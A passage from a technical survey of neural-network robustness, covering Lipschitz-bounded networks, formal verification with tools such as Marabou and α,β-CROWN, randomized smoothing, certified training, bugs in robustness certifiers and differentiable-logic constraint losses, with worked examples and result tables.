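Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, report a similar benefit for Lipschitz-bounded networks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a single score f(x), their training minimises

(average f over class −1) − (average f over class +1) + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart, as far as a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. The last term penalises images that the network misclassifies or classifies with a score closer to zero than m.

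This loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another over the shortest average distance. Here, optimal transport pairs images of one class with images of the other. Serrurier and colleagues proved that, for a function that minimises the loss exactly, the gradient at an image points along the line to its partner. If the classes are separate and m is small enough, moving a distance of |f(x)| along that line leads exactly to the decision boundary. For example, if one class lies at 1 on a number line and the other at −1, f(x) = x is one function that minimises the loss. At x = 1, the score is 1, and the boundary is one unit away towards the other class.

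For the exact solution, an attack that follows the gradient also shows how the image would have to change to belong to the other class. Trained networks only approximate this solution. On images of clothes and faces, following the gradient produced visible and sensible changes, but the results on ImageNet were less clear.

The researchers compared their networks with ordinary ones of similar architecture. They measured fidelity by replacing sets of pixels with noise and correlating the drop in score with the pixels' gradient-based importance. They measured instability by how much the ranking of pixels changed between nearby images.

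| Dataset | Fidelity: Lipschitz | Fidelity: ordinary | Instability: Lipschitz | Instability: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustaches) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The Lipschitz-bounded networks did better in every comparison, though only barely for fidelity on cats and dogs. Their best fidelity, 0.244, is still a weak correlation, so the gradient predicts only a small part of how the score changes.

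A comparison with human data gives stronger evidence. The ClickMe dataset records which parts of ImageNet pictures people consider important for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues' networks matched these records more closely than over 100 other networks did, including one trained specifically for this task.

The Lipschitz-bounded networks were less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network (67% compared with 75%) and took three to six times as long to train. They also used a different loss and activation function, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound. The human data show that the gradients fall on sensible parts of the picture, but they do not measure whether seeing a gradient helps anyone predict what the network will do next.

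## Which definitions can be checked or proved for a trained network?

Every definition requires all inputs in an ε-ball to satisfy a condition, written P in the table. For classification robustness (CR), for example, P is argmax f(x) = y. The ball contains too many inputs to test individually, so an engineer can test random ones, search for one that violates P, or try to prove that none does. Casadio and colleagues define a metric for each approach.

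| Metric | What it measures over a dataset | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint accuracy | average share of random points in each ball that satisfy P | how often ordinary noise causes a violation |
| Constraint security | share of balls in which an attack finds no violation | how well the network resists that attack |
| Constraint satisfaction | share of balls in which every point satisfies P | how often the definition really holds |

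If every point in a ball satisfies P, neither sampling nor an attack can find a violation there, so constraint satisfaction never exceeds the other two metrics. Either constraint accuracy or constraint security can be the higher of the two. If one point in a million violates P, constraint accuracy stays near 100%, but a good attack can reduce constraint security to zero. An attack can also miss violations if it optimizes for something other than violating P. For example, an attack that only lowers the true class's score would never find the jump from 51% to 91% that violates standard robustness (SR).

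For CR, constraint satisfaction is the same as true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but Chiron and colleagues give limits on both sides:

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The certified share of inputs is at most the truly robust share, because a valid certificate exists only for robust inputs. The share that withstands attack is at least the truly robust share, because no attack succeeds on a robust input. The gap between the certified share and the share that withstands attack consists of inputs for which both the proof and the attack failed, and it can be small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified that 95.74% of an MNIST network's predictions could not change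 within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. Their attacks failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so the true share lies between these two figures.

### Two neurons, four cases

To prove CR, a solver looks for a counterexample and shows that there is none. Marabou, the verifier that Casadio and colleagues used, takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output that describes an error. The answer is SAT if some input meets both conditions, and UNSAT if none does, which proves the property. For CR on a ReLU network, such a solver works roughly as follows:

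1. Limit each pixel to the range from x̂ᵢ − ε to x̂ᵢ + ε.
2. Write each linear layer as a set of equations, z = Wa + b, where a is the previous layer's output.
3. Write each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0.
4. Add the error condition, that some rival class scores at least as high as the true class.
5. Choose a case for each ReLU. All the conditions are now linear, so a standard method, linear programming, can find an input that meets them or prove that there is none. If there is none, try the next combination of cases.

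Consider a network with two pixels and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 0.35 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A positive score means class A. At the grey image x̂ = (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs output 0 and the score is 0.35. A counterexample is an image in the ball with a score of 0 or less. The table gives the lowest score in each case.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | f(x) becomes | Lowest at ε = 0.15 | Lowest at ε = 0.2 |
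|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| on | off | 0.35 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| off | on | 1.35 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| on | on | 1.35 − 2x₁ | 0.05 | −0.05 |

At ε = 0.15, no case contains a counterexample, so the solver returns UNSAT and CR holds. At ε = 0.2, it returns SAT with a counterexample, such as the image (0.7, 0.5), which scores −0.05.

The lowest score in the ball is 0.35 − 2ε, so CR holds for every ε below 0.175. Bosman, Berger and colleagues call this limit the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They estimate it for each image with a variant of binary search that runs verifier queries for several values of ε in parallel and can stop some early when another finishes. The critical ε gives more information than robust accuracy at a fixed ε, which counts an image that barely passes the same as one that passes easily.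 For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are much larger.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The number of cases doubles with every ReLU. Solvers can skip many of them. For instance, if a neuron's input stays positive throughout the ball, only one of its two cases is possible. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

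The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the puzzle is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. A ReLU network can encode it as follows:

1. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Together these ranges form an ε-ball with ε = 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5.
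2. For each clause, add a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "A or not B or C", this is ReLU(B − A − C).
3. For each variable x, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Ask for an input at which all these quantities are zero.

Such an input exists only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and so every other problem in NP. Verification is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. Half of the formulas have solutions, and the organisers know the right answer to every query.

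NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real queries are easier. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) used the verifier Marabou on an Airbus prototype with roughly 8,000 ReLUs, which would give about 10²⁴⁰⁸ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. With over six hours allowed per query and 80 hours per image, the analysis was completed for 1,097 of 1,145 images.

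They checked each image for 30 combinations of pixel noise and a uniform change in brightness. To encode the brightness change, they placed an extra layer in front of the network that adds a single input value to every pixel. A network that is robust at one ε is robust at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is still a counterexample at every larger one. Reusing answers in this way settled 59% of the queries without running the solver.

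### Bounds in place of cases

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools have converged on bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, for all inputs in the ball at once. If the lower bound on the true class's score minus another class's score is positive, the network cannot predict that other class for any input in the ball.

The simplest limits are intervals. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.15, the input to each ReLU lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so each ReLU outputs at most 0.3 and f(x) ≥ 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25. This does not prove CR, although CR holds. The estimate is too low because it is calculated as if both ReLUs could output 0.3 for the same image.

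Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping track of the pixels. Between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.3)/2. Substituting this line for both ReLUs gives

f(x) ≥ 0.05 − (x₁ − 0.5) ≥ −0.10

The pixel x₂ cancels because it raises one neuron's input and lowers the other's. The bound is closer to the true minimum of 0.05 but still negative. At ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.05, which proves CR without splitting any ReLU.

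When the bound is too weak, the tool splits a ReLU into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. At ε = 0.15, if the first ReLU is off, the score is at least 0.05, so that case is proved. If it is on, the bound is still −0.10, so the tool must split the second ReLU too. The proof then needs three cases instead of four, and the reduction can be much larger in a large network.

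The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs these calculations on graphics processors. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the tool uses gradient steps to search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. The β stands for multipliers that build each split's condition, such as z ≥ 0, into the bound. The method is incomplete without splitting, meaning it can return "unknown", but splitting lets it settle any query on a ReLU network given enough time and exact arithmetic.

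α,β-CROWN won the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, note. In 2025, it scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It settled 2,575 queries, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

It won again in July 2026 against 12 other tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

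The scores are for comparing tools and do not measure how robust networks usually are. Some benchmarks leave out images that a basic method can verify, and many networks are small or specially trained. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their queries allow changes of just 1/255 per pixel. The largest image network has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries change only one pixel. Bosman and colleagues note that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks with billions of parameters.

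### Queries for the other definitions

The other definitions need different error conditions. A counterexample to CR is an input in the ball at which a rival class ties with or beats the true class. A counterexample to strong classification robustness (SCR) is an input in the ball at which the true class's score is η or less, which is a single linear condition on raw scores. If the scores are probabilities, the softmax makes this condition harder to encode. With two classes, the condition can still be linear in the logits, because a probability above 0.52 is equivalent to a logit lead above log(0.52/0.48), about 0.08. With more classes, the verifier has to handle the softmax, as PyRAT can.

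SR fails if any score rises or falls by more than δ. The centre x̂ is fixed, so the engineer can compute f(x̂) in advance and treat it as a constant. For ten scores, this gives 20 linear conditions, and SR is violated if any one of them holds. SR is therefore about as easy to write down as CR.

Lipschitz robustness (LR) fails if some score changes by more than L·‖x − x̂‖, a limit that depends on the input. Under ℓ∞, the solver can still use linear conditions. A rise in score violates LR if it exceeds L times the change in every pixel, in either direction, which takes two conditions per pixel, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. But these conditions link inputs to outputs, which the competition's older file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, did not support. One benchmark with a similar property worked around this by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in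 2026, can express such links directly.

The larger difficulty is that the change LR permits shrinks to zero at the centre, x̂. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, the line bounding each ReLU from above is at 0.1 where the ReLU outputs 0. At x̂, the linear bound therefore allows the score to be 0.2 below its true value. SR with δ = 0.3 permits a change larger than this error, and the bound proves that SR holds. LR permits no change at x̂, so the bound cannot prove LR for any L.

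Dividing the ball into smaller boxes reduces the error, but some remains at x̂ as long as a ReLU can switch within the central box. Splitting both ReLUs removes the error and proves LR with L = 2, but a large network may have too many ReLUs to split. Rounding causes a similar problem near x̂, where even a tiny numerical error can look like a violation. Casadio and colleagues concluded that LR was not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

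Another approach is to bound the network's slope rather than its output. LR holds if the outputs for any two inputs in the ball differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, because LR only compares each input with the centre. The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant. It can be far below the global constant because many ReLUs never switch within a small ball. For instance, both ReLUs in the example stay off around the image (0.2, 0.5) for any ε below 0.15, so the local constant there is 0, while the global constant is 2.

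Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant under ℓ2. They first work out each neuron's range of slopes within the ball. A ReLU that stays on has a slope of 1, one that stays off has a slope of 0, and one that can switch may have any average slope in between. They then use these ranges in a semidefinite programme, which they split into small problems and solve one layer at a time, so the computation grows linearly with the network's depth. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the network's slope at the ball's centre. Automatic differentiation gives that slope directly, but the slope at one point is not an upper bound for the whole ball.

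### What each kind of training leaves to prove

Data augmentation and adversarial training produce networks with no built-in certificate, so proving their robustness requires a separate verifier. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a known Lipschitz bound L, which the margin rule uses to give a certificate for each prediction. Randomized smoothing and certified training also prepare a network for proof.

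| Training | What a proof needs for each image | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation or adversarial training | a run of an outside verifier, which may end in "unknown" | the trained network |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | one forward pass | the trained network, mostly under ℓ2 |
| Training with noise, then smoothing | thousands of forward passes | the smoothed classifier, with a small chance of error |
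| Certified training | a pass of interval or linear bounds, sometimes more | the trained network |

A more robust network can be harder to verify. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the critical ε in most cases but also generally increased the computation needed for verification. For their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

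For the two-neuron network, the Lipschitz certificate takes a single division to compute, but it guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius than the solver proved. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so L is at most 2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.35/2 = 0.175, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. This guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.175/√2, about 0.124, whereas the solver proved CR at ε = 0.15.

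**Randomized smoothing** obtains a certificate from random noise and works with any base network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the base network on each copy, and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability that the base network picks the winning class and p_B the probability that it picks the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

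R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

The formula is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, however steep the base network is. With two classes, the prediction changes only when this quantity falls to zero, so it stays the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The worst case is a flat decision boundary, where the radius equals the distance to the boundary. For the 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier, the formula gives 1.79 for every σ, which matches the exact calculation.

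Nobody knows p_A exactly, so engineers estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If the network assigns class A to all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, p_A is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee is probabilistic and that greater confidence requires more computation.

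Smoothing also helps explain how a network can withstand random noise but fail under attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained on noise of up to 8/255 handled that noise well but almost always failed under PGD. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation (σ = 0.018), the certified radius would be only 0.07, even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all received the same class. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 25 times that radius. A larger σ allows larger radii, but the base network must then recognise much noisier images.

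**Certified training** includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. The usual form, interval bound propagation, tracks a centre c and a half-width r for each neuron's range. A linear layer turns these into

c′ = Wc + b  and  r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. At the output, it combines the lowest possible score of the true class with the highest possible score of every rival and computes the cross-entropy from these. The result is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, while PGD finds a lower bound. A low value therefore proves robustness around that training image.

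Computing the intervals takes about twice as much work as an ordinary forward pass, but they can be very loose, as with the bound of −0.25 above. Training then has to reduce the network's response more than robustness requires, which can lower accuracy. Bosman and colleagues describe certified training in general as computationally demanding and often unstable. A small amount of it can be combined with adversarial training. One of the competition's vision transformers was trained mainly with PGD, plus an interval loss with a weight of 0.01.

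### When a certificate is wrong

A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes SoundnessBench, a set of queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. A tool that reports a proof on one of these queries probably has a bug.

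Rounding makes even counterexamples uncertain. In 2025, the organisers found some counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed an error of 10⁻⁶ in the output, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. They changed the rules in 2026, so a counterexample that works only with a small tolerance still earns points but cannot count against another tool's proof.

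Lipschitz certificates are much simpler to compute, but Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in the program that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo Nets. They trained an MNIST network without any robustness method, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This left the network's output essentially unchanged, because halving the input to a ReLU halves its output. The program nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

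The cause was a bug in a rescaling step of the power method, which made the program compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for layers with tiny weights. An L that is ten times too small makes the certified radius ten times too large. Rounding a very small constant to zero could have a similar effect. A separate bug made the program certify, at every radius, any output in which all classes tied, although a tie lies on the decision boundary.

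Even with these bugs fixed, the certificates could be too large, because the power method approaches a layer's spectral norm from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of eight layers, the product is about 8% too low and the certificates are about 8% too large. If the random starting vector is at right angles to the direction the layer stretches most, the method can fail to converge to the norm at all.

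Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root n more times undoes the squaring. The overestimate shrinks toward zero as n grows because the largest singular value increasingly dominates the others. The table shows both methods for a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, with the power method starting halfway between the two singular directions.

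| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

An engineer can stop Gram iteration at any round and still have a valid upper bound. Stopping early only makes the certificates smaller.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier based on this method in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code written in it. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and whenever it shortens a number, it adds an upper bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that never underestimates them. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and doesn't cover some floating-point issues.

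The stricter calculation reduced the certified share very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. Each certificate took about 8 milliseconds after the bounds were computed, which took 20 minutes for a clothing classifier and several hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The CIFAR-10 network reached just 57.7% clean accuracy.

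## What happens when a network trained for one definition is tested on another?

If a network satisfies one definition exactly, we can deduce which others it satisfies. But training only pushes a network towards a definition, so we need experiments to find out whether training for one helps with another. The most direct test comes from the study that compared the four definitions. *Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021) reported the first version of this study, and the 2022 version added proofs from the verifier Marabou.

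The same small network was trained in eight ways on each of two datasets of greyscale images, both with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 images of clothes, each 28 × 28 pixels. The other dataset contains 16,830 images of German traffic signs, each 48 × 48 pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons and ten output scores, limited to between −100 and 100. All the robust training used ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives clean accuracy.

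| Training | Fashion-MNIST (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Augmentation with random noise | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation with FGSM | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Constraint loss for SR | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Constraint loss for SCR | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Constraint loss for LR | 86.6 | 93.1 |
| Cross-entropy as the constraint loss | 87.6 | 92.4 |

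Adversarial training lost 3.1 points on clothes and 8.9 on traffic signs, while no other method lost more than 1.6. This may be partly because adversarial training used only attacked images, whereas the constraint-loss networks also trained on clean images, with five times the weight.

### From a formula to a loss

A constraint loss starts as a logical formula. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, gave the translation rules that Casadio and colleagues used:

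| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(0, t − t′) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, while a product is zero if either is. The loss of the whole formula is therefore zero exactly when the formula holds. There is no separate rule for "not", so an engineer first rewrites the formula to remove it. For example, "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t. A strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal.

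Three of the definitions need only the first rule:

- **Standard robustness (SR):** max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)
- **Lipschitz robustness (LR):** max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L·‖x − x̂‖)
- **Strong classification robustness (SCR):** max(0, η − f_y(x))

Each loss measures the violation at one input x, but the definitions concern every x in the ε-ball. DL2 therefore alternates between a search and a weight update:

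1. Write the negation of the formula, such as "the output changes by more than δ", and translate it into a loss.
2. Run PGD to find an input in the ball that makes this loss as low as possible, and so violates the original formula.
3. Compute the original formula's loss at that input, and change the weights to lower it.

The search uses projection to keep x in the ball. An engineer could instead add the distance from x̂ as another term in the loss, but Fischer and colleagues explain that the terms can differ so much in size that a gradient method follows only one of them.

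For classification robustness (CR), Casadio and colleagues used augmentation as a substitute for a constraint loss, because of the argmax. But an engineer can instead require the true class to outscore each rival, and Fischer and colleagues had already used this rewriting in a language for searching for inputs. Ignoring ties, it gives the loss

Σᵢ max(0, f_i(x) − f_y(x))

with the sum over all rivals. If the true class scores 1.0 and two rivals score 3.0 and 1.4, the loss is 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4.

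The last network in the accuracy table was also trained towards CR. Casadio and colleagues included it as a control and used the cross-entropy on attacked images as its constraint loss. A low enough cross-entropy throughout the ball guarantees CR, as explained in the discussion of adversarial training.

### An attack for each definition

The same perturbed image can satisfy one definition and violate another, so the researchers measured constraint security separately for SR, SCR and LR attacks, using PGD at a range of attack sizes.

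Adversarial training defended best against SR and SCR attacks, followed by training for LR. The LR-trained networks resisted both SR and LR attacks better than the SR-trained ones. Training for SCR did not help against SR attacks. LR attacks succeeded most often against every network, and only the LR-trained network for clothes showed some resistance to them.

Data augmentation did worse than ordinary training on these small networks, even though it slightly raised their clean accuracy. One possible cause is that adding two copies of every image triples the number of weight updates in 100 passes through the data, and cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores up. With δ fixed at 10, a network with larger scores violates SR more easily. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Casadio and colleagues saw the same trend under SCR attacks, where the threshold of 0.52 is so close to zero that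 the size of the scores should hardly matter.

On an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did improve robustness over ordinary training, so the result on small networks is weak evidence about augmentation in general. At both sizes, augmentation produced less robust networks than adversarial training and all the constraint losses.

### Proofs for 200 images

Casadio and colleagues then used the verifier Marabou to try to prove CR, SR and LR for 200 test images from each dataset. To make this manageable, they trained smaller networks with 30 hidden neurons, so the accuracies and attack results above come from different networks. The table shows constraint satisfaction on Fashion-MNIST, meaning the share of images for which Marabou proved the property.

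| Network trained for | CR proved | SR proved (δ = 10) | LR proved (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | at most 1.5% | at most 1.5% | 0% |
| SR | 2% | 65.8% | 0% |
| LR | 34% | 100% | 0% |

The SR-trained network's 2% for CR is only four images out of 200, hardly different from the ordinary network's result. The 65.8% cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, since that would be 131.6 images. Perhaps the verifier did not finish on some images.

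The traffic-sign network trained for LR satisfied SR on 97% of images. Training for SCR raised CR satisfaction only slightly, and the researchers describe this effect as an order of magnitude smaller than the one for LR and SR. They conclude that engineers get better results by training for a stronger property than the one they want to prove. The experiment does not isolate the effect of training for a stronger property, because the definitions also had different limits.

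### A stronger definition or a tighter limit?

At these settings, LR limits the change in a score within the ball to 1, while SR limits it to 10. The test uses the SR limit, so the LR-trained network had trained against a limit ten times tighter than the one it was tested on.

Suppose PGD finds an input at the edge of the ball where a score has changed by 5. The SR constraint loss is max(0, 5 − 10) = 0, so SR training does not change the network. The LR constraint loss is 5 − 1 = 4, so LR training continues to reduce the change. PGD can also miss the worst input in the ball. If the largest change it finds is 9.9, the SR loss is zero, but the verifier may find a change of 10.1 elsewhere and report a violation. LR training aims for a limit of 1, which leaves a wide margin below 10 for such misses.

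The same difference could explain the CR results. By the margin rule, if each score can change by up to 10, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only when the margin is above 20, but if each score can change by only up to 1, a margin above 2 is enough. The LR-trained network could therefore satisfy CR on many more images even if the Lipschitz form of the constraint gave no special benefit.

A fairer experiment would have compared LR training at L = 10 with SR training at δ = 1, then tested both with δ = 10. At the edge of the ball, where PGD usually ends, the two losses are identical, so the resulting networks would probably be similar. The actual experiment supports the more modest recommendation to train for a tighter limit than the one to be proved.

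### Scores that can all rise together

Training for SCR barely improved CR, although SCR is supposed to imply it. That implication holds for probabilities, and these networks produced raw scores.

When SCR is measured on raw scores, a network can satisfy it without becoming more robust. For example, if a network's ten scores all lie between −40 and 40, adding 50 to each makes every score at least 10, so SCR holds for every input, including those the network misclassifies. The predicted classes do not change, so CR does not change either. Cross-entropy also stays the same if it uses a softmax, as is usual, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

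Gradient training can move towards this solution by raising the constants the last layer adds to its outputs. The researchers did not report whether their networks did so, but the loss did not penalise it. The poor result for SCR is therefore weak evidence about networks that output probabilities, and it does not contradict the implication.

### Did every network really violate LR?

A 0% result for LR could mean that every image had a real violation or that the verifier failed to prove a property that held. Both are plausible because LR is so hard to prove near the centre of the ball.

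The attacks suggest that most of the violations were real, since an LR attack succeeds only when it finds an input that breaks the inequality. This is less clear for the LR-trained network on Fashion-MNIST, because the attack failed on some of its images. However, the attacked network had 100 hidden neurons, while the verified one had 30.

A quick test could have settled many of the cases without a solver. A ReLU network is almost always exactly linear very close to an image. Under ℓ∞, a score's maximum rate of change there is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes with respect to the pixels. If that sum is above 10 for any score, LR with L = 10 fails in a ball of any size around the image.

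With 784 pixels, an average slope of 0.013 is enough to push the sum above the limit of 10, so a network trained only for accuracy, with scores that can reach 100, will very likely exceed it. A sum below 10 would not prove LR, because the network may become steeper elsewhere in the ball, but it would identify the images for which the verifier's result needs explaining.

### SR and LR under later attacks

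In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues tested constraint losses on a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, and compared DL2 with a fuzzy logic, in which truth is a number between 0 and 1. All figures are percentages of test images, and each attack used PGD with 30 restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | SR held on random samples | SR held under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
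| Ordinary | 99.30 | 85.64 | 0.49 |
| DL2 loss | 96.96 | 98.08 | 92.38 |
| Fuzzy-logic loss | 86.27 | 99.15 | 92.18 |

The DL2 loss raised resistance to SR attacks from 0.49% to 92.38% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.34 points. The reported figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of the last ten passes through the data, chosen by results on the test set.

The fuzzy-logic network withstood the SR attack on 92.18% of images but classified only 86.27% correctly, so at least 5.91% of images were both misclassified and stable under attack.

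How much we can infer about CR from these results depends on the scale of the outputs. Noise of up to 0.3 per pixel would usually move an ordinary network's raw scores by far more than 0.05, yet the ordinary network satisfied SR on 85.64% of random samples. This suggests that the outputs were probabilities. If so, SR with δ = 0.05 also implies CR for any image that the network classifies correctly with a margin above 0.1, which would include most MNIST digits. The δ of 0.05 was much stricter than the δ of 10 on raw scores in the earlier study.

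The same paper tested LR on the gliding drone's controller, with L = 0.3. Here the error column gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the controller's output and the target output.

| Training | Error | LR held on random samples | LR held under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00036 | 57.81% | 0% |
| DL2 loss | 0.00185 | 100% | 71.88% |
| Fuzzy-logic loss | 0.00217 | 100% | 93.75% |

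Both losses made the controller much more robust, but the error grew fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with fuzzy logic. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 test states. If so, the controller withstood the attack on 46 of them with DL2 and on 60 with fuzzy logic.

LR was the hardest of the four properties in the drone experiment. The other three limited the controller's output in particular situations, such as when the drone was far above its path. With DL2, the controllers satisfied each of these three properties under attack on at least 95% of states, and their errors were smaller than for LR.

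The drone results show that LR training can succeed against attacks on a small network with six inputs, whereas it barely did so on images in the earlier study. These results are not proofs of robustness, and Flinkow and colleagues caution that training with such losses gives almost no formal guarantees.

### Why a loss of zero can be a problem

DL2 and the fuzzy logics are differentiable logics, systems of rules that turn formulas into losses that a network can train on. DL2's loss and its gradient are both zero as soon as the formula holds, however narrowly. Training therefore stops widening the margin, and an attack that tries to raise this loss has no direction to follow, even when a violation is close by.

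Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, 2026) also object that DL2's guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly zero, which it never is in practice. The guarantee does not explain why reducing the loss from 3 to 1, for example, should bring the network closer to satisfying the formula. They argue for a logic in which truth comes in degrees throughout. A network whose output changes by 10.01 violates SR with δ = 10 and one whose output changes by 9.99 satisfies it, although the two may behave almost identically.

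The rules for combining formulas can also cause trouble. Some fuzzy logics score "A and B" by whichever part is less true, so the gradient improves only that part. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can give both parts a gradient while also producing the same result however the parts are grouped and scoring "A and A" the same as A.

Quantitative linear logic (QLL) gives up the last of these. It scores t ≤ t′ as t − t′, without cutting the result off at zero, so a negative number means that the comparison holds with room to spare. If A and B have losses a and b, it uses

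A and B: (1/p) · log(exp(pa) + exp(pb))

A or B: −(1/p) · log(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb))

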